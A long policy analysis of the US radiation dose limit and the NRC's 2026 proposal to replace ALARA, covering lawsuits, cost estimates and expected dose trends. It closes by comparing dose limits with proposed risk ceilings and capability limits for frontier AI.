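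The American limit protects individuals less well over a whole career. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Policy and Technical Direction to Revise Radiation Protection Regulations* (2012), staff who wanted a limit of 2 rem a year pointed out that international and American advisory bodies recommend keeping a worker's lifetime dose below 100 rem. A worker who receives the current limit of 5 rem every year reaches 100 rem in 20 years, while a worker who receives 2 rem a year takes 50. ICRP estimates that 100 rem carries a 4% added risk of fatal cancer.

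Staff found that a small number of people still received doses close to the limit each year, and the rules did not guarantee that each of them would stay below a cumulative dose of 100 rem. Annual counts don't show whether these are the same people each year. If they are, optimization has not protected them well, and the limit is their main protection.

Separate limits for the skin and the eyes guard against deterministic effects, which occur only above a threshold dose. A limit can therefore provide nearly all the protection needed against these effects, if regulators have the threshold right.

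The American limit for the lens of the eye, 15 rem a year, may be too high. In 2011, ICRP lowered its estimate of the threshold for cataracts to 50 rad, which for X-rays and gamma rays is about 50 rem. It recommended a limit of 2 rem a year, averaged over five years. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an advisory body chartered by Congress, later recommended 5 rem a year.

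The NRC proposes to keep its annual limit of 15 rem to the eyes. It calls the new findings preliminary and notes that the limit is less than half of ICRP's new threshold of 50 rem. This comparison is misleading because ICRP's evidence concerned cumulative doses. A worker who received 15 rem every year would pass the threshold in the fourth year.

### An exception that nobody has used

American law already allows workers to exceed the annual dose limit in some circumstances. In its 1991 rules, the NRC replaced the old formula that let some workers receive up to 12 rem in a year with the "planned special exposure." According to the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, this was for infrequent cases in which losing the old formula might severely handicap an operator.

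The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lets a worker receive an extra dose of up to the annual limit in a year and five times that limit over a lifetime. For whole-body dose, the extra is up to 5 rem in a year and 25 rem in total. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Planned special exposures* (2010) lets the employer authorize this dose only in an exceptional situation when alternatives are unavailable or impractical. NRC guidance suggests using this provision for people with critical skills who are essential to a particular job.

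Licensees have to report each use of the exception. The NRC has never received a report, so it concludes that no licensee has used the exception since 1991.

Operators could no longer expose some workers to 12 rem a year, but in 35 years none has used the remedy, perhaps because none needed it. If so, the flat limit of 5 rem has hardly constrained anyone.

The NRC thinks the paperwork probably discouraged employers from using planned special exposures. Employers must establish the worker's lifetime dose history before the job. The NRC's *Records of planned special exposures* also requires them to record the exceptional circumstances, what they did, why it was necessary and which manager authorized it. They must then send the NRC a written report and tell the worker the estimated dose within 30 days.

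Paperwork alone is a weak explanation for why no reactor manager has chosen to exceed the limit in 35 years. A manager who could gain about $1 million in sales by restarting a reactor a day sooner would have a strong reason to fill in the forms. If the forms deterred every manager, the gain from exceeding the limit must usually have been small, probably because another welder was available to do the work.

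But managers may have had other reasons to hold back. A company that reports giving a worker up to twice the usual annual limit can expect questions from inspectors and perhaps journalists. Many people think the limit separates safe doses from dangerous ones, so it may constrain employers even where the law lets them exceed it.

The lack of reports also reveals little about industrial radiography, because most radiography firms have state licenses and would presumably report to the state.

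It may be just as well that the exception has gone unused. The NRC guidance notes that the rule doesn't require the workers to be volunteers, though employers may choose to ask for volunteers.

### Lower numbers that depend on the limit

Employers must monitor a worker who is likely to receive more than 10% of a limit, which for whole-body dose means 0.5 rem a year. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, used the same fraction in 1957, when it set the maximum dose for the public at a tenth of the maximum for workers. Britain's investigation level of 15 mSv is three quarters of its annual limit for workers, though British law states it as a dose rather than a fraction.

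When a rule sets a threshold as a fraction of the dose limit, changing the limit also changes the threshold. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions that sought, among other things, to raise the workers' limit to 10 rem. If the NRC had agreed, the monitoring threshold would have doubled to 1 rem. Of the 59,338 records that showed a measurable dose in 2024, only 625 reached that level. Employers could then have stopped monitoring many workers, and they would have struggled to optimize doses they didn't measure.

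They might not have stopped, though, since they already give badges to many people whom the 10% rule doesn't cover.

Other low numbers are not tied to the limit by a fixed ratio. The NRC left its main 1975 objectives for reactor releases unchanged when it cut the public limit from 500 to 100 mrem, so those objectives went from under 2% of the limit to 8%.

Limits can also influence decisions before they become law. When the designers of CENTRACO, the French waste plant, set their constraint and redesigned the smelting plant, they were preparing for the 20 mSv limit that ICRP had recommended in 1990, so they lowered planned doses before the law required it.

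A single plant can't show how widespread this was. It would be better evidence if the yearly number of French and British workers above 20 mSv fell after 1990 but before the two countries changed their laws. Even then, an analyst would have to separate the effect of the coming limit from the general decline in doses at the time.

### Limits in injury suits

In American courts, the dose limit can decide a case even when the plaintiff's dose was far below it. When a worker or neighbor who develops cancer sues the company that handled the radioactive material, the court has to decide how careful the company should have been. If the court uses the dose limit as the standard, a company that stayed below it wins, whereas under ALARA the plaintiff can argue that the company should have done more.

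More than 2,000 people sued over injuries they attributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The trial judge used both the NRC's design objectives and the legal limits to define the operators' duty. Operators would not be liable for releases below the objectives, and they would breach their duty if releases exceeded the limits. For releases in between, plaintiffs could try to prove that the operators had not used their best efforts to reduce them.

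The Third Circuit rejected this scheme in *In re TMI* (1995) and held that the limits alone defined the duty. It noted that under the NRC's own regulations, the design objectives "are not to be construed as radiation protection standards." It also objected that ALARA would let juries decide, plant by plant, how much radiation was acceptable, although Congress had given that question to the federal government. An operator that acted diligently and in good faith could still be found liable, because it couldn't have known what a jury would consider reasonable.

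The ruling also favored the plaintiffs in some respects. The operators admitted that radioactivity at the edge of the site had exceeded a legal limit, so the court held that they had breached their duty, regardless of their efforts. Plaintiffs didn't have to show that they had personally received more than the limit, but they did have to prove that the accident had exposed them to radiation and that the exposure had caused their illness.

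Courts have also applied the federal limits in workers' suits. In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison*, a nuclear plant worker claimed that the company had a duty to avoid exposing him to "excessive" radiation, but he did not define "excessive". The trial court used the federal limit for workers, and the appeals court upheld the result in 1994.

The scope of the *O'Conner* appeals ruling is less clear. The NRC reported in 1994 that the ruling made NRC regulations "the sole measure" of the company's duty, but those regulations included ALARA as well as the limits. The Third Circuit also observed that the ruling had not expressly discussed the standard of care. *In re TMI* is therefore a much clearer authority for excluding ALARA.

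Where courts follow *In re TMI*, a neighbor who received a tenth of the limit can't win by showing that a cheap filter would have halved the dose. British prosecutors can use a similar argument against an employer. The American approach gives companies a predictable standard, but it may leave people harmed by an avoidable dose below the limit without compensation.

That protection for companies no longer applies everywhere. In the Eighth Circuit's *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation* (2024), two sisters blamed their cancers on uranium waste near a creek in the St. Louis area. The companies argued that only federal dose limits could define their duty, but the court let the sisters rely on state standards of care as well.

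The court based this on a 1988 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents. The amendment tells courts to apply state law in such cases unless it conflicts with one section of the federal code, and the judges found no dose limits in that section. They also cited a 1986 statement by the NRC that it did not regard compliance with its regulations as a safe harbor from liability under state law.

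The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) called this ruling wrong but advised the Supreme Court to wait, partly because nobody had yet shown that the federal and Missouri standards differed in a way that mattered to the case. On May 18, the Court declined to hear the companies' appeal (Nuclear News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination*, 2026).

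Five other federal appeals courts treat the federal rules as the exclusive standard, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's note *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split in Place* (2026). A company that stays within the limits therefore has a strong defense in Pennsylvania, but a jury in Missouri may still consider whether it took reasonable care.

Even a uniform rule in favor of the limits might not settle every case. The trial judge in St. Louis held that the federal dose rules could apply only to Cotter, because it was the only defendant with a federal license.

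### Why the United States kept 5 rem

The NRC has given two explanations for not adopting ICRP's lower limit in 1991. In 2012 its staff said the final rule could not include the lower figure because the public had never had a chance to comment on it. In 2026 the NRC cited its regulatory experience. Both explanations may be true. The commissioners knew about ICRP's new recommendations, because the NRC had instructed its staff to check the notice accompanying the rule against them. But a missed round of public comment can't explain why the limit is still 5 rem today.

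Newer risk estimates gave the NRC a reason to reconsider its dose limit for workers. Most of its radiation protection rules are based on a risk of 1.25 in 10,000 per rem. By 2012 the accepted estimate was about four times as high, at 5 in 10,000, though it covered a somewhat wider range of harm. To bring the risk at the limit back to its original level, the NRC would have had to cut the limit from 5 rem to 1.25 rem.

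In 2012, NRC staff proposed exploring a limit of 2 rem, with a way for employers to request a higher one. They wrote that the vast majority of American doses were already below international limits, and they credited ALARA for this rather than the American limit. They were concerned about the few people whose doses remained near 5 rem.

Most companies and professional groups the staff consulted opposed any reduction, warning that it could disrupt health care and other licensed work and lead to more violations. Some argued that the United States used stronger radiation sources and performed more procedures than many other countries. The staff asked for supporting detail but received little.

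These objections suggest that the limit still matters. A firm whose workers never come near 2 rem would lose little if 2 rem became the maximum. Some of the objectors may have had workers whose doses exceeded that level. Others may have wanted room for a job that gives workers higher doses than planned, in which case the limit affects their planning even though their average doses are low.

The low doses also made it difficult to justify the change on cost-benefit grounds. In the 2024 data, 102 radiographers received 2 rem or more. The portion of their doses above 2 rem totaled roughly 80 person-rem, assuming each dose was in the middle of its range. Eliminating that excess would be worth about $420,000 a year at the NRC's dollar value per person-rem, and if firms shared the same work among more people, the collective dose wouldn't fall. The NRC's records omit most radiography firms, so the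 national figure would be higher, but the main argument for a lower limit is still fairness to a small number of people.

The NRC's procedures put that argument at a disadvantage. Staff warned that many of their proposals would not count as necessary for "adequate protection," the basic standard that American nuclear plants must meet. To impose those proposals on existing licensees, the NRC would have had to justify them with both quantified benefits and qualitative arguments. The more optimization had already reduced most people's doses, the smaller the quantified benefits would be.

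In December 2012, the NRC's commissioners refused to let staff develop the case for a lower limit. They gave no reasons in their decision, *Staff Requirements* (2012), but they told staff to improve ALARA guidance for the parts of the industry that needed it and to keep discussing how to protect people near the limit. This suggests the commissioners preferred to deal with the highest doses through optimization.

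Staff kept working on other revisions and asked for public comment in 2014. They received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, and judged that most opposed the changes, largely because commenters doubted that the safety benefits justified the costs. The NRC abandoned the effort in 2016, saying its existing rules still provided adequate protection.

Low doses probably made these refusals easier, but not inevitable. Most other countries with large nuclear industries also require optimization, and they adopted ICRP's lower limit anyway. In the United States, optimization's success removed much of the pressure to tighten the limit. If the NRC now repeals ALARA, workers will depend more on a 5 rem limit that the agency chose when it thought radiation was about a quarter as harmful as it does now.

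## The United States plan to keep the limits and drop ALARA

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed deleting ALARA, the duty to optimize, from its regulations while keeping the limit of 5 rem a year for workers. If that duty keeps doses low, doses should rise once it is repealed. No other event comes as close to an experiment on what ALARA does, but the result would be hard to interpret because the proposal would also make the limits easier to exceed and would let every operator continue its current practices.

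### From the executive order to the proposed rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025. It set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Section 5(b) required the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate radiation limits". A determinate limit is a fixed number, so deciding whether a dose complies takes no judgment about what is reasonable. The NRC had until November 2026 to finish.

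In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a government energy research laboratory, published a review of radiation standards. According to the NRC, the laboratory suggested raising the public limit of 100 mrem a year, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The NRC did not propose this, but it asked the public what level would be appropriate if the limit went up.

The Department of Energy, which sets the radiation rules for its own sites, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026, as McDermott noted when reporting the NRC's plan that July.

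The NRC announced its proposal on July 1 and published it on July 15, with comments due by August 31. Senator Patty Murray asked for more time. Nieh (2026), the NRC's chairman, replied that 45 days was enough and pointed to a public meeting staff held on August 10.

The final rule is late. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that tracks the NRC's rulemaking, listed it for December 31, 2026. By September, the think tank listed it for February 17, 2027. In early December 2026, the rule was still a proposal, so ALARA remained law.

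Even the February date looks hard to meet. A White House office has to review the final text, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance estimates that the office takes 70 days on average to review NRC rules. At that pace, the NRC would have to submit the text by about December 9. The rule would take effect 30 days after publication, in mid-March at the earliest, and the NRC could still change any of its provisions before then.

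### What would replace ALARA

The NRC calls the replacement a "graded approach to dose management". Employers would have to take more protective measures as actual or expected doses passed fixed thresholds. The NRC gives three examples for workers:

| Expected dose in a year | What applies above it |
|---|---|
| 100 mrem | The employer must train the worker in radiation safety |
| 500 mrem | The employer must monitor the worker's dose |
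| 5 rem | The employer must stop, or use a procedure for exceeding the limit |

All three thresholds already exist. The graded approach relies on current requirements such as training, monitoring and warning signs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). None of the NRC's examples would require anything new between 500 mrem and 5 rem for someone who already has training and a badge. The NRC plans to suggest further thresholds, and measures such as shielding or extra planning, in separate guidance.

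In the 2024 data, 2,312 records fall in the wide gap between the second and third thresholds, and they cover nearly all the workers for whom a duty to reduce doses matters most.

The planned guidance would fill part of this gap with a cost-benefit test. An employer could decline a protective measure that cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided, the value the NRC already uses in its analyses. Employers could skip the analysis for public exposure if the expected dose was below 25 mrem a year.

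This test is much the same as ICRP's optimization calculation, with the value of avoiding a person-rem set at $5,200. A plant that had always used that value would have no reason to change its shielding, but the NRC says many companies spend far more than that to avoid a person-rem. In the shielding example, if a plant cut its value from $10,400 to $5,200, the optimal dose would double from about 0.03 to 0.06 rem per worker. In ICRP's ventilation model, the same cut would raise the optimal dose by about 41%, and neither increase would bring anyone near the limit.

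The test would be optional, though, and the underlying duty would have a different purpose. The NRC defines the graded approach as a way to provide reasonable assurance that doses stay within the limit. ALARA requires an employer whose workers receive 3 rem to consider whether a cheap shield could reduce that to 2. Under the new definition, the employer could argue that 3 rem is already safely below the 5 rem limit. Employers might still buy the shield because of the guidance, but an inspector would have little basis in the definition alone for insisting on it.

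### Looser limits

The proposal keeps the numerical dose limits but adds exceptions to them. The most important is the "planned occupational dose limit extension", which would let workers use dose allowance left over from earlier years. The employer would start with 25 rem, five times the annual limit, and subtract the worker's dose from the current year and the previous four. The worker could receive the remainder, up to a total of 10 rem in the current year.

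A worker who received 1 rem in each of the past four years and 1 rem so far this year would have an unused allowance of 20 rem, but the annual maximum of 10 rem would limit the worker to 9 more this year. If the worker received all 9, the unused allowance the following year would be 12 rem, enough for another 10. Two years at 10 rem would add about 0.8% to the worker's risk of fatal cancer by ICRP's estimate. The worker could receive in one year the 10 rem that ICRP's recommended limit allows over five years.

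This resembles the pre-1994 formula. An extension would be easier to use than the planned special exposure, the existing exception that nobody has reported using. It would require only five years of dose history, written approval in advance and an explanation to the worker of the expected dose and its risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy would not be eligible, and the limit for the eyes could not be extended.

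If operators start using extensions, that will be good evidence that the 5 rem limit was binding on some jobs. If they don't, it will be less plausible that paperwork is why they never used the existing exception.

Limits for the public would also loosen. Any operator could apply for a public limit above 100 mrem a year, and the current 500 mrem maximum for such requests would end. The NRC would decide case by case, and it expects to approve higher limits outside a site's boundary mostly for short periods or small populations. With their consent, adults caring for a patient sent home after treatment with radioactive material could receive up to 5 rem per course of treatment.

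The constraint on releases to air would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year, and the NRC would extend the new figure to the design objectives for reactor releases. At the accepted risk estimate, 70 years of exposure adds a fatal cancer risk of 3.5 in 10,000 at 10 mrem a year and about 9 in 10,000 at 25 mrem. An operator that reached 25 mrem would have to report its releases every year and consider corrective measures worth their cost. If no measure was worth its cost, the operator could propose a higher constraint that was still below the public limit.

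The change may matter little for most hospitals and laboratories, since the EPA found none above 10 mrem in the early 1990s. It could matter more at power reactors, whose main objectives for liquids and gases now add up to 8 mrem. The EPA's separate limit for nuclear power operations is 25 mrem to the whole body, so a constraint of 25 mrem would leave almost no margin below it. This comparison is approximate because the two doses are calculated differently.

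These changes complicate the experiment, because if more workers exceed 5 rem after 2027, the cause could be the repeal of ALARA or the new extensions.

### Keeping the linear model

The NRC kept the linear model (LNT) even though it plans to drop ALARA, which the executive order treats as a consequence of LNT. It found no alternative model that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation, and no agreed threshold below which radiation is harmless. It cited a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem.

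That finding ruled out relying on determinate limits alone. Such limits can prevent skin burns by keeping doses below the threshold for harm, but a 5 rem limit can't prevent cancer this way if any threshold for cancer is at most 1 rem.

It also undermines the case for dropping ALARA. If risk keeps rising with dose between 1 and 5 rem, reducing a worker's dose from 4 rem to 3 lowers that worker's risk. In 2024, 625 dose records were at 1 rem or more. Even a critic of LNT who accepted the highest threshold the review allowed would have a reason to keep reducing those doses.

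The NRC writes that reducing public doses below the limit is not in itself necessary for health and safety, and serves to keep a margin below the limit. This is hard to reconcile with its value of $5,200 per person-rem, which it calculates by assuming that each rem avoided slightly lowers the risk of cancer. If the only purpose of reducing doses were to stay within the limit, avoiding a person-rem among people already at a tenth of the limit would be worth almost nothing.

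The two positions are compatible if "necessary" means legally necessary. American law requires adequate protection, and the NRC has decided that its limits provide it. Further reductions can still be valuable even if the law doesn't require them. On that reading, though, the NRC has made a policy choice about how much cheap protection to require, which the science of low doses doesn't settle.

The NRC (2026) said in its press release that ALARA can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit". The 90,579 workers in the NRC's 2024 data received a total of 6,816 person-rem. Doubling that would cause about four more cancer deaths for each year of exposure, according to the risk estimate behind the $5,200 figure. About 18,000 of these workers will probably die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect four more. The lack of a measurable benefit therefore doesn't show whether ALARA has a real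 benefit of that size or none.

### Whether ALARA has a stopping point

The NRC's main complaint is that operators have often applied ALARA "without a reasonable stopping point". It says employers were supposed to ask whether a reduction in dose was worth the effort, but have come to assume they should use any available means to reduce it. Fear of enforcement makes this worse, because nobody can say in advance how much reduction is enough.

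Optimization does have a stopping point in principle, so the complaint is about practice. IRPA, which wants to keep optimization, partly agrees with it.

The NRC cites as evidence that companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and that most spend well above $5,200. This spending isn't necessarily wasteful, since scarce labor can justify the higher values, as the NRC accepted in 2022.

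The complaint about enforcement is also weaker for reactors, because the NRC's sanctions for ALARA failures there were mild. A hospital or radiography firm with less legal help may well find a vague duty more intimidating than a reactor operator would.

The NRC could take the less drastic step of keeping the duty and declaring that nobody has to spend more than $5,200 per person-rem. It considered clarifying ALARA but concluded that this would not solve the problem for good. That conclusion is reasonable, since the NRC had already explained in 1991 and 2021 that the duty was modest, and in its view practice did not follow. But its new guidance would depend on the same kind of clarification, and if managers ignored earlier statements about what was reasonable, they may ignore the new one too.

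Repeal would also leave in place INPO's comparisons between plants, the pressure that most clearly lacks a stopping point. A manager who overspends to climb the ranking would still have the same reason to do so.

### What the savings are worth

The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the NRC $704,000. These are small sums for a rule that covers every reactor and thousands of other licensees. An industry with 100 gigawatts of capacity, running 92% of the time and selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour, takes in about $32 billion a year. Industry's savings are about 0.03% of that.

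Some of the savings have little to do with reducing doses. The proposal would cut paperwork by about 37,000 hours a year, nearly nine tenths of it in industrial radiography. At an assumed $100 an hour, the paperwork cut alone would save about $3.7 million a year. *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*, an article in the magazine of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, says the rule would amend the part of the regulations that governs radiography licenses. Among other changes, the NRC would delete the list of duties for a radiography firm's radiation safety officer, which mentions ALARA.

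The NRC's value per person-rem makes it possible to compare the savings with the harm from any increase in dose:

$9.53 million ÷ $5,200 = about 1,830 person-rem

That 1,830 person-rem is 27% of the 2024 collective dose. If repeal raised the collective dose by more than this, the added harm would outweigh industry's savings under the NRC's own method. The true break-even point is probably lower, because the $5,200 is in 2014 dollars and would be higher after inflation. The 2024 total also leaves out hospitals and most radiographers, so 1,830 person-rem is a smaller percentage of the dose to all workers. The proposal's summary of costs and benefits has no figure for harm from higher doses.

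Supporters of repeal can reply that the estimate misses the most important benefits. The NRC acknowledges that it could not quantify everything, and argues that excessive caution at very low doses may do more harm than the radiation by discouraging nuclear power. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that the changes could bring "meaningful" savings. According to McDermott, Nieh told reporters that clearer requirements could help companies designing small reactors move faster. If clearer rules brought one 1,000-megawatt reactor into service ten days sooner, the extra electricity sales would roughly equal a year of the NRC's estimated savings.

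Thinner shielding would save little. Each extra centimeter in the shielding example halves the dose, so a designer who let doses rise tenfold would save only 3.3 cm, or about $6,600. Simpler ventilation, fewer remote tools or shorter arguments with regulators could save more. So might the proposal's plan to relax the dose criteria for certain accident analyses from 2.5 or 6.3 rem to 10 rem, but that change is separate from dropping ALARA.

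A direct estimate of ALARA's share of the cost of nuclear power would be better evidence than any of this, but it would be hard to produce. Much of the equipment that plants buy to reduce radiation doses also shortens shutdowns, so ALARA would look expensive or almost free depending on how an accountant divided the cost between the two purposes.

ALARA may have been wasteful at particular plants, but the NRC hasn't shown that it is a major reason why nuclear power is expensive, and the agency's most concrete estimate suggests that it isn't.

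### Whether 5 rem is low enough without ALARA

The health physicist Kathryn Higley objects that without ALARA, the 5 rem limit may need to come down.

The history of the limit supports this. When ICRP chose 5 rem in 1977, it relied on average doses of about a tenth of that to keep the average worker's risk below 1 in 10,000 a year. Today's higher risk estimate gives these yearly figures:

- at the 2024 average of 0.16 rem, the added risk is about 0.8 in 10,000
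- at the 5 rem limit, it is 25 in 10,000

The average worker meets the old standard only because doses are far below the 5 rem limit. Someone who received 5 rem every year would exceed the old standard 25 times over. The limit was tolerable when workers rarely reached it, but may not be as a planning target.

The NRC responds that the limits alone provide adequate protection, and that annual limits are tools for managing long-term risk rather than boundaries between safety and danger. In a public defense of the plan, it denied that removing ALARA is a retreat from radiation protection. Its best practical argument is that most operators won't increase doses much, so few people will face the risk at the limit. That argument depends on operators continuing to do voluntarily what the law now requires, which is a weak basis for calling the limit sufficient on its own.

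Higley's argument doesn't show that the limit must be cut immediately. If doses stay where they are, a lower limit would change little for most workers. The case for a lower limit is strongest for the few hundred people a year who receive more than 1 or 2 rem, because repealing ALARA would end the duty meant to reduce their doses, and the extensions could let some of them receive more. In 2012, the NRC's commissioners preferred better guidance on ALARA to a 2 rem limit, and repeal would remove that alternative.

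Another objection concerns international law. Article 15 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty the United States has joined, includes ALARA, as do the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation. The NRC replies that compliance with its new rules would count as optimization. This reply would be more persuasive if the cost-benefit test were compulsory. The IAEA defines optimization as finding the level of protection that makes doses as low as reasonably achievable, while the NRC's definition of the graded approach mentions only staying within the limit.

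### What each side expects to happen to doses

The NRC expects existing operators to change little. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) points out that companies that comply with the current rules would already comply with the new ones and could keep their programs. Defenders of ALARA such as the Health Physics Society have reason to expect doses to rise gradually once the NRC drops it.

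The NRC's position contains a tension between saving money and leaving doses unchanged. If doses don't change, the savings must come from paperwork or from measures that barely reduced doses. If companies save a lot by giving up effective protection, doses must rise. The NRC could defend a modest rise as worth the money, but it couldn't also say that doses hadn't changed.

The competing explanations for low doses lead to different predictions:

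| Main cause of low doses | Reactor workers after repeal | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to optimize | Doses rise but stay well below 5 rem | Radiographers' doses rise; companies lower their value per person-rem |
| Costly shutdowns and INPO's comparisons | Little change | Any rise is mainly among licensees without these pressures |
| The dose limit | Little change from repeal alone | Operators use extensions and more workers exceed 5 rem |

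Reactors have the best data. The average collective dose per reactor has been unusually steady, between 52 and 65 person-rem since 2016, so several years above 65 would stand out. The number of people who receive 2 rem or more is much less useful because it already varies widely from year to year.

Even a clear rise in dose could have causes other than the repeal of ALARA. Old plants need more repairs, and restarting a closed reactor or extending another's life may add to crews' exposure. Comparing the dose from the same task before and after repeal, such as opening the same reactor vessel, would rule out some of these causes. The amount each plant will spend to avoid one person-rem would be better evidence, since a manager who cuts it from $20,000 to $5,200 has plainly decided to accept more dose.

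Radiography would be a better place to look for an effect of the law, because its firms lack INPO's comparisons and have less to gain from finishing early. But most of these firms hold state licenses and don't have to report doses to the NRC. If some states repealed ALARA later than others, researchers could compare the two groups, but only if the states collected the doses. Researchers might also have little time to make the comparison. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) that states may have to revise their own rules. The NRC wants the states' versions of this provision to be essentially identical to its own, so a state that wanted to keep ALARA might not be able to.

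The proposal would also make the evidence worse. Employers would not have to report workers' monitoring results below a new threshold, and operators whose releases stayed below 25 mrem would keep their annual data on site for inspectors instead of sending it in. Employers could also switch to newer methods of calculating dose without case-by-case approval, so recorded doses from inhaled uranium could fall even if workers inhaled just as much.

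The change also has no single starting date. The Department of Energy dropped ALARA a year or more before the NRC's rule could take effect, so its sites may provide the earliest results. In the summer of 2026, NRC inspectors stopped checking reactors' collective doses against their plans. Some companies might have relaxed their efforts then because they cared mainly about inspections, while others might wait until 2027 for the law to change.

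The results will take years to appear in any case. The NRC published its 2024 dose data in March 2026. On the same schedule, data for 2027 would appear in early 2029, and data for 2028, the first full year without ALARA, would appear in 2030.

Plants could still be following ALARA voluntarily by then, hiding most of the effect of dropping the requirement. They won't remove shielding or replace low-cobalt valves with worse ones just because a regulation has changed. Their health physicists learned the job under ALARA, and their procedures and training courses refer to it throughout. Some companies may also keep their programs as a defense in injury suits, at least where courts let juries consider more than the federal limits. Doses could therefore stay low for a decade even if the legal duty originally brought them down.

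New reactors should show an effect sooner, since their designers have no existing program to continue. An engineer who starts work in 2027 will have no legal duty to optimize when deciding how much shielding to install and how far to separate pipes from walkways. The forecast doses in license applications could show a change years before anyone works in the reactors, though small reactors differ so much from existing ones that a fair comparison will be difficult.

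## Whether a risk ceiling for frontier AI would bind

An American employer can look up the dose limit and use a badge to check whether a worker is below it. AI developers have no comparable standard for catastrophic risk. Safety standards for car electronics and aircraft software can specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers of frontier AI must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

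### Proposed ceilings

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of numerical risk ceilings already used in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call an annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on country and industry.

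Koessler and colleagues suggested similar wording for AI, such as a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They left X and Y open in that wording and argued that regulators had the most legitimacy to set such thresholds.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, thinks people would accept a risk of extinction closer to 1 in 100 million a year (PC Gamer, *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). He argues that if 1 in 10 million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the figure for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (press article, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, 2025).

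Russell's ceiling is lenient by some existing standards, although it sounds extremely strict. The Swiss environment office treats a probability of 1 in a billion a year as unacceptable for an accident at a fixed installation that kills 1,000 people. Russell's looser figure, 1 in 100 million a year, allows ten times that probability for the death of everyone. His reasoning also makes extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a nuclear meltdown, and most people would probably want a much larger factor.

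Instead of a risk ceiling, developers have mostly set capability thresholds, which are things a model can do that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that this is how they usually express acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses whether developers' safety policies set numerical risk tolerances. One developer scored 0% because its policy had none, and also scored 0% for consulting the public or regulators about what risk to tolerate.

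| Type of limit | What it measures | Example | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | Probability of a defined catastrophe | Russell's 1 in 100 million a year for extinction | The developer must reduce the risk or stop |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons | The developer must add safeguards |
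| Compute threshold | Computation used in training | 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act | The developer must test the model and report serious incidents |
| Capability limit | How capable a model is overall | OpenAI's 2026 proposal, with no number yet | Developers wait until safeguards catch up |

The biological weapons example comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A capability threshold like this one doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm. A model might be able to help make a weapon, but the probability of harm could still be low if very few people want one or if safeguards stop nearly all of those who do. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds set this way may allow much more risk from one capability than from another.

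### The 2026 dispute over capability limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

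A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

- loss = the average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)
- perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text.

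Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

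In radiation terms, OpenAI's proposal would limit the strength of the source rather than the dose. A capable model with good safeguards might pose little risk, just as a strong source behind a thick wall can deliver a low dose.

An enforced capability limit would bind much sooner than a dose limit. Employers gain nothing from a worker's dose itself, and tolerate it only because avoiding it costs money. AI developers compete to make their models more capable, so a limit just beyond today's best models would soon stop at least one of them.

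Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

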